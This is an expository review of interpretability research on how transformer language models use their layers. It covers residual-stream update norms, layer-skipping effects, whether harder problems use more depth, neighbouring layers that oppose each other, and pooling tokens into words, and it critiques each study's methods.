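Csordás and colleagues measured the norm of each layer's updates relative to that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. This ratio stayed fairly level through the first half of the model and then dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention.

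The relative norm should decline somewhat, because the stream grows as the layers add to it. If the stream is a sum of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length, another vector of that length has a relative norm of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.22 for 20 vectors, 0.16 for 40 and 0.11 for 80. This decline is gradual, so it can't explain a sharp drop in the middle of the network.

The cosine similarity between each update and the residual stream changed at about the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative until around the middle of the model, where it became positive again. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as features being erased and positive values as features being strengthened, but acknowledge that this may not hold under superposition.

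The cosine profile was similar in all the Llama and Qwen models tested, but the drop in relative norm differed between them. Updates in the Qwen 3 models stayed more even across layers, and in the 32-billion-parameter version the early layers had smaller relative updates than the late ones.

### Late layers have little effect on later tokens

In the layer-skipping experiments described earlier, late layers affected the predictions but had little effect on later updates. To separate a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on later tokens, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at positions up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect only at the positions after it. In this test, skipping a layer in the second half, apart from a few at the top, had very little effect on updates or predictions.

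The architecture accounts for some of this. An update at "hot" can reach "dog" only through the attention blocks of higher layers, so later updates have fewer blocks to carry them, and the last layer's update can't reach "dog" at all. But this would produce a gradual decline, and the effect fell sharply with about 40 layers still left. The result also fits the models that He and colleagues trained, in which heads in the last third of the layers did just as well when their values came from the token embedding alone.

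A more local test subtracts one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. The test identified scattered pairs of layers, often far apart, in which the later layer responded strongly to the earlier one. Csordás and colleagues suggest that some of these pairs belong to mechanisms such as induction heads. Later layers in this model therefore seem to build on earlier ones through particular connections, rather than through every layer using the one below it.

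Logit lens results support the view that layers in the second half of the model refine what earlier layers computed. The lens's predictions start to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where layers stop affecting later tokens.

Results on multiple-choice questions suggest a larger role for late layers. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* measured how the vectors at every position in a prompt vary together, in 14 models and on 12 benchmarks. The vectors' effective rank was lowest in the middle layers and rose again later, when the vectors for the context and the answer options developed a more distinct structure. The paper interprets this as a sign that late layers compare the answers.

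But the measure includes every position in the prompt. If Csordás and colleagues' result holds for these models, what late layers write at an answer option's tokens hardly affects the position where the model answers. The structure could come from each token's vector changing to predict the word that follows it. To show that the structure is a comparison of answers, researchers would have to disrupt it only at the options and only in late layers, then see whether the model's choice changes.

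### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, longer problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*, an average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$. If layer 10 has an effect of 3, layer 30 an effect of 1 and all others none, the score is 15. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty on either set.

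Csordás and colleagues also tested individual prompts by replacing the residual stream at one position and layer with an average vector and checking whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model, and the numbers for later steps did not matter for more layers than the rest. They conclude that no composition is happening.

This conclusion is too strong. The replacement test shows when the information has left a number's position, but the model could still combine the numbers in sequence at the position where it answers. The depth score also wouldn't change if a harder problem increased the effect of every layer by the same proportion. And MATH solutions include their intermediate results, so even a hard problem may not require many steps at any single token.

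Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided the last of these problems in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* by requiring a one-word answer. Each of their stories gives a chain of family relations and stops just before the conclusion. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". They tested models from five model families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten relations.

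In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge in the logit lens at the same layer for short and long stories. In four of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began several layers earlier for short stories. These models may finish short chains sooner, or they may run the same steps for both lengths but show the answer earlier for short stories because they assign it a higher probability.

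Curth and colleagues then used activation patching to follow one relation through the model. They changed a single word, such as "brother" to "father", and looked for the positions and layers where patching restored the original answer. In longer stories, information about the relation generally left its position earlier. It also tended to reach the final token earlier, though not in stories with more varied relations.

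The main patching stories contained only brothers and sisters before the change. A brother's brother is normally just another brother, so a longer chain adds text but little reasoning. The earlier movement of information could therefore be a response to the length of the story.

Models trained on a specific task provide clearer evidence. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the right answer emerged in later layers for longer chains, especially in larger models. However, these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models with lighter fine-tuning of the attention blocks kept their language ability and handled the longer chains, but the logit lens showed them solving short and long stories at similar depths. Patching, however, showed that both sets of models used more layers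 to move information when the chains were longer.

Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, although the evidence is a manual inspection of four examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same material made little difference. Transformers can therefore learn to use extra layers for extra steps, but ordinary pretraining seems to encourage this only weakly. The two studies disagree slightly about pretrained models, since one found no adaptation and the other found a little, but their tasks, positions and measures all differed. Running both sets of measurements on the same stories would do much to settle the disagreement.

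Curth and colleagues also found that, in almost all the models, the probability of family words fell again in the final layers and the predictions became more spread out. Refinement in the last layers may therefore include making the model less confident, not just sharpening the prediction.

### Do deeper models compute anything new?

Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models generally performed better, even after they controlled for width. The extra layers could compute features that a shallower model lacks, or they could divide the same computation into smaller steps.

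The researchers trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. The researchers conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the smaller one's computation over more layers.

Some of this match is unavoidable because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next one. Their first and last layers therefore have similar functions, and any gradual change in between would tend to line up by relative depth. Even the best-matching layers may not match closely. If the larger model computes new features, they should be in the part of its vectors that no map from the smaller model can predict. The result also comes from a single pair of models. It is evidence against a large block of entirely new computation at the top of the larger model, but much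 weaker evidence against new features spread throughout its layers.

### Abstract rules in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that abstract reasoning depends mainly on the middle layers. For their main measure, they record the length of each attention head's output as Qwen3-8B answers ten grade-school maths questions. For every pair of heads, they estimate how much information the two lengths provide together, but not separately, about the lengths at the next token. They classify heads with a lot of this joint information, relative to the information that both heads share, as "composition-oriented". These heads were most common in the middle layers.

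The name implies more than the measure can establish. A head that copies "hot" and a head that copies "cold" could produce outputs of the same length, so the measure doesn't show what either head moves or whether the model combines it into a new feature.

In a second, much more relevant experiment, Zhang and colleagues made four-word sequences with a common pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow ABBA. They trained a classifier to identify the pattern from a layer's update, then tested it on sequences with none of the same words. The classifier was most accurate in the middle layers, where the token itself also became harder to identify. This is good evidence for a feature that depends on how tokens relate to one another rather than on which tokens they are. It doesn't show that the middle layers are the first to compute the feature, since an update can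 repeat information already in the stream.

They also removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in different orders. Removing composition-oriented heads first reduced accuracy most, removing the opposite kind first reduced it least, and random removal fell in between. Because the composition-oriented heads are concentrated in the middle layers, the larger drop may show only that heads in those layers matter more. A fairer comparison would remove random heads from the same layers.

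The middle-layer result is consistent with the evidence that models assemble words in early layers. A model can join "po" and "or" in its second layer and recognize an ABBA pattern much later, because the pattern involves comparing whole words.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In many models, layers partly correct the layer just before them. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that different layers made at the same token, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or aligned. This opposition between neighbouring layers was strongest in the first two thirds of each model.

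A cosine of −0.2 is large in magnitude for vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, because the cosine between random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of only 1/64, or about 0.016. Two layers' outputs could also oppose each other because each always contains some fixed vector. To allow for this, Patrawala and colleagues compared the real pairs with outputs drawn independently from the two layers. A typical opposing pair was still about three standard deviations from what independent draws would give.

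The cosines also vary a lot around the average. They formed two groups, a large one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1, so Patrawala and colleagues counted a pair of layers as opposing when the cosine was below −0.1. Of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B, about 12 were opposing at a line break but fewer than 8 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts. Many of these tokens depend heavily on context, and the count rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text.

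The models learn this behaviour during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. By 21%, opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. Most of it comes from MLP blocks, whose updates pointed against those of the previous MLP block and the attention block just before them. Updates from different attention blocks tended to point in similar directions.

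Opposition was absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models. Self-repair in GPT-2 small, where researchers have studied it in most detail, therefore can't depend on opposition.

To test whether a layer responds to the previous layer's update, Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of that update in the layer's input. When they doubled it, the layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the opposition disappeared, and in some layers the cosine between the two updates became positive. The opposition changed almost linearly with the strength of the previous update. This is strong evidence that the layer's update depends on the previous one, and that they don't oppose each other merely because both respond to something else.

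The experiment doesn't show why the layer responds in this way. A layer that only adjusts a feature's strength, moving it halfway towards a target of 1, would produce the same pattern without ever rejecting the feature. If the previous layer had written 1.5, this layer would add −0.25. If we doubled the previous update to 3, it would add −1, and if we removed that update, it would add +0.5.

### When a negative cosine doesn't mean removal

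The cosine compares whole vectors, each of which may contain many features, so a negative cosine doesn't necessarily mean that one layer has deleted a feature written by another. In the following examples, the "animal" feature has the direction (1, 0) and the "food" feature has the direction (0, 1), except in the last row, where "food" is (−0.5, 0.87).

| Previous update | Next update | Cosine | What happens to the features |
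|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | The next layer removes "animal" |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | The next layer removes "animal" and doubles "food" |
| (1, 1) | (−0.2, −0.2) | −1 | Both features become 20% weaker |
| (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | The next layer adds "food", and "animal" keeps its full strength |

So a layer can remove a feature completely when the cosine is zero, and can weaken it only slightly when the cosine is −1. The case in the last row could occur under superposition, because the features' directions overlap. A probe for "animal" would then give a lower reading, but a dictionary with both directions could still recover each feature at full strength.

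If two updates have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels 20% of the first. The cancelling part makes up only 4% of the second update's squared length, and the other 96% can add or change other features. So even where layers systematically oppose each other, most of what they write could be accumulation.

### Which directions a layer cancels

Patrawala and colleagues looked inside the cosine with the *Jacobian* of the next layer, a matrix $J$ that describes how its update responds to a small change in its input. If we add a small vector $\Delta$ to the stream, the layer's update changes by about $J\Delta$, so the stream after the layer has changed by

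$$\Delta + J\Delta = (I + J)\,\Delta$$

If $J\Delta = \lambda\Delta$, the layer multiplies the change $\Delta$ by $1+\lambda$. It cancels the change when $\lambda = -1$, passes it through unaffected when $\lambda = 0$, and increases it by half when $\lambda = 0.5$.

The eigenvectors of a Jacobian $J$ aren't generally perpendicular, so Patrawala and colleagues used the symmetric matrix $\bar J = \tfrac12(J + J^\top)$, whose eigenvectors are. $\bar J$ is enough to tell whether the layer writes along a change $\Delta$ or against it, because $\Delta\cdot J\Delta = \Delta\cdot\bar J\Delta$. They split the previous update into components along the eigenvectors of $\bar J$ and recorded the eigenvalues for the 50 largest components. They did this for 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other and 50 in which they didn't.

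The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5 in the opposing cases and around 0 in the others. This suggests that the next layer opposes some parts of the previous update and strengthens others, rather than just shrinking the whole update. But the 50 components contained only a little more than 15% of the update's squared length, so the analysis leaves out most of the update. Even for a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the 50 largest components would contain about 10%.

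An eigenvalue of −1 also doesn't show that the layer discards the information. Consider a layer that rotates every small change in some plane by 90 degrees:

$$I+J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation moves information to a different direction in the stream without losing any. But both eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix $\bar J$ are −1, which Patrawala and colleagues would interpret as complete reversal. The matrix leaves out exactly the part of $J$ that moves the information to the new direction. A layer that replaces "or" with "poor", or "dog" with a food feature, might do something similar, so cancelling a direction can be part of composition.

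Patrawala and colleagues suggest a different explanation, *propose-and-reject*, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" features at "202" in "1,808,202", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They say they haven't tested this.

The propose-and-reject idea fits the split between cancelled and strengthened directions, and the larger number of opposing layers at tokens that need context. But the same results could also come from a model that recodes features as it learns more about their context, or one that writes an intermediate result, uses it in the next layer and then clears it. A direct test would identify features that one layer writes and the next removes, then change the context so that a removed feature becomes the right one. If propose-and-reject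 is correct, the next layer should keep that feature and remove the competing ones.

Nearly three quarters of the eigenvalues of $\bar J$ were negative in the example that Patrawala and colleagues show, so the layer may counteract changes in most directions, whether or not the previous layer made those changes. Adding random vectors to the stream would show how much of the layer's response is specific to the previous layer's update.

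Csordás and colleagues' results are compatible with this kind of correction because their cosines compare each update with the whole stream, not just with the previous update. If the stream consists of 16 perpendicular updates of equal length, and the next update has a cosine of −0.2 with the last of them and 0 with the others, its cosine with the whole stream is only −0.05. If it also aligns slightly with the older updates, that cosine can be positive, so a layer can correct the previous layer's update while strengthening the stream as a whole.

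### Merging tokens into words and phrases

If a model builds meaning from words to phrases, it might treat each phrase as a single unit above some layer. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (2026) tested this by *pooling*. At a chosen layer, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas replaced the vectors for the tokens in a word with a single vector and ran the remaining layers on the shorter sequence. They did the same for phrases, which they identified with a separate grammar parser.

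The models had to name a word from its definition, give a synonym or give a more general term. Aljaafari and colleagues pooled the fragments of each word, either by averaging their vectors or by keeping only the last one. They counted only the prompts that a model answered correctly without pooling. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the definition task with each kind of pooling.

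| Depth of pooling | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, last | Qwen 2.5 3B, average | Qwen 2.5 3B, last | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 2B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0 | 100.0 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 23.5 | 98.5 |
| 25% | 5.9 | 94.6 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 16.2 | 88.5 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 60.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 31.0 | 62.7 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 8.3 |

Aljaafari and colleagues found no steady build-up from tokens to phrases. Accuracy fluctuated across layers, and pooling phrases caused sharp losses on the synonym and general-term tasks. They conclude that composition is spread across many layers and that models don't reliably form phrases as units. They also claim that larger models are more fragile, but their results are mixed, since Llama 3 8B was more robust than the 3B version.

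A decoder can store a whole phrase at its last token, so pooling can affect a model even if it represents the phrase well, contrary to the test's assumption. Suppose the food feature has a strength of 1 at "dog" and 0 at "hot". Averaging the two vectors reduces it to 0.5, and a later neuron that responds only above 0.6 would not respond. The model would fail even though it had combined the words correctly. Pooling phrases in a prompt as short as "happy is a synonym of" also leaves the model with very few vectors, some of which may mix the question with the word it is about.

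Another objection is that no model encounters pooled vectors in training, so the later layers may fail because the input is unfamiliar. Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls for this on fine-tuned models. The figures below give the accuracy after pooling a quarter of the way up, averaged over their four pooling methods:

| Intervention | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 3B | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
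| Merge the fragments of each word | 67.4% | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| The same, but restore the original vector lengths | 58.5% | 67.1% | 95.0% |
| Merge random groups of tokens | 23.8% | 39.0% | 37.0% |
| Copy the merged vector to every position in the word | 21.2% | 3.0% | 9.7% |

They argue that unfamiliar activations can't be the cause, because merging the fragments of one word does less damage than merging random groups of tokens. That difference is evidence that the fragments already belong together, as the work on word formation would predict, but it doesn't explain the damage that remains. The last row strengthens the objection. Copying the merged vector keeps the sequence at its original length but nearly destroys performance in two of the models, so the later layers are evidently very sensitive to unfamiliar patterns. Restoring the vector lengths tests only one way an activation can be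 unfamiliar.

Some of the other results also fit the idea that words form in early layers. In Llama 3 8B, averaging the fragments lowered the score by 25 points at the bottom of the model but by only 6 points a quarter of the way up, where the last fragment often already represents the whole word. The smaller losses higher up are less informative, because the late layers of many models make little use of earlier positions anyway.

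The losses from keeping only the last fragment are harder to reconcile with it. In Llama 2, that fragment's vector is often enough by layers 5–7 for the model to write out the whole word, yet Llama 3 8B lost almost all its accuracy when Aljaafari and colleagues discarded the other fragments at layer 8. Later heads may still depend on information from those fragments, but the size of the loss suggests a more general disruption, perhaps because the method removed a position that many heads attend to by default. Pooling removed only about 10% of the positions in these prompts, and averaging the same fragments did little harm. Qwen lost far less, but its tokenizer splits fewer of these words, so pooling removed only about 3% of its positions.

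A better test of whether the last fragment is sufficient would keep the sequence intact, block later tokens from attending to the word's earlier fragments, and vary the layer at which the blocking starts. If the model has combined the fragments into a representation of the word by layer 8, blocking that attention from layer 8 onwards should have little effect. The same test would work for "hot dog", with "hot" as the blocked position.
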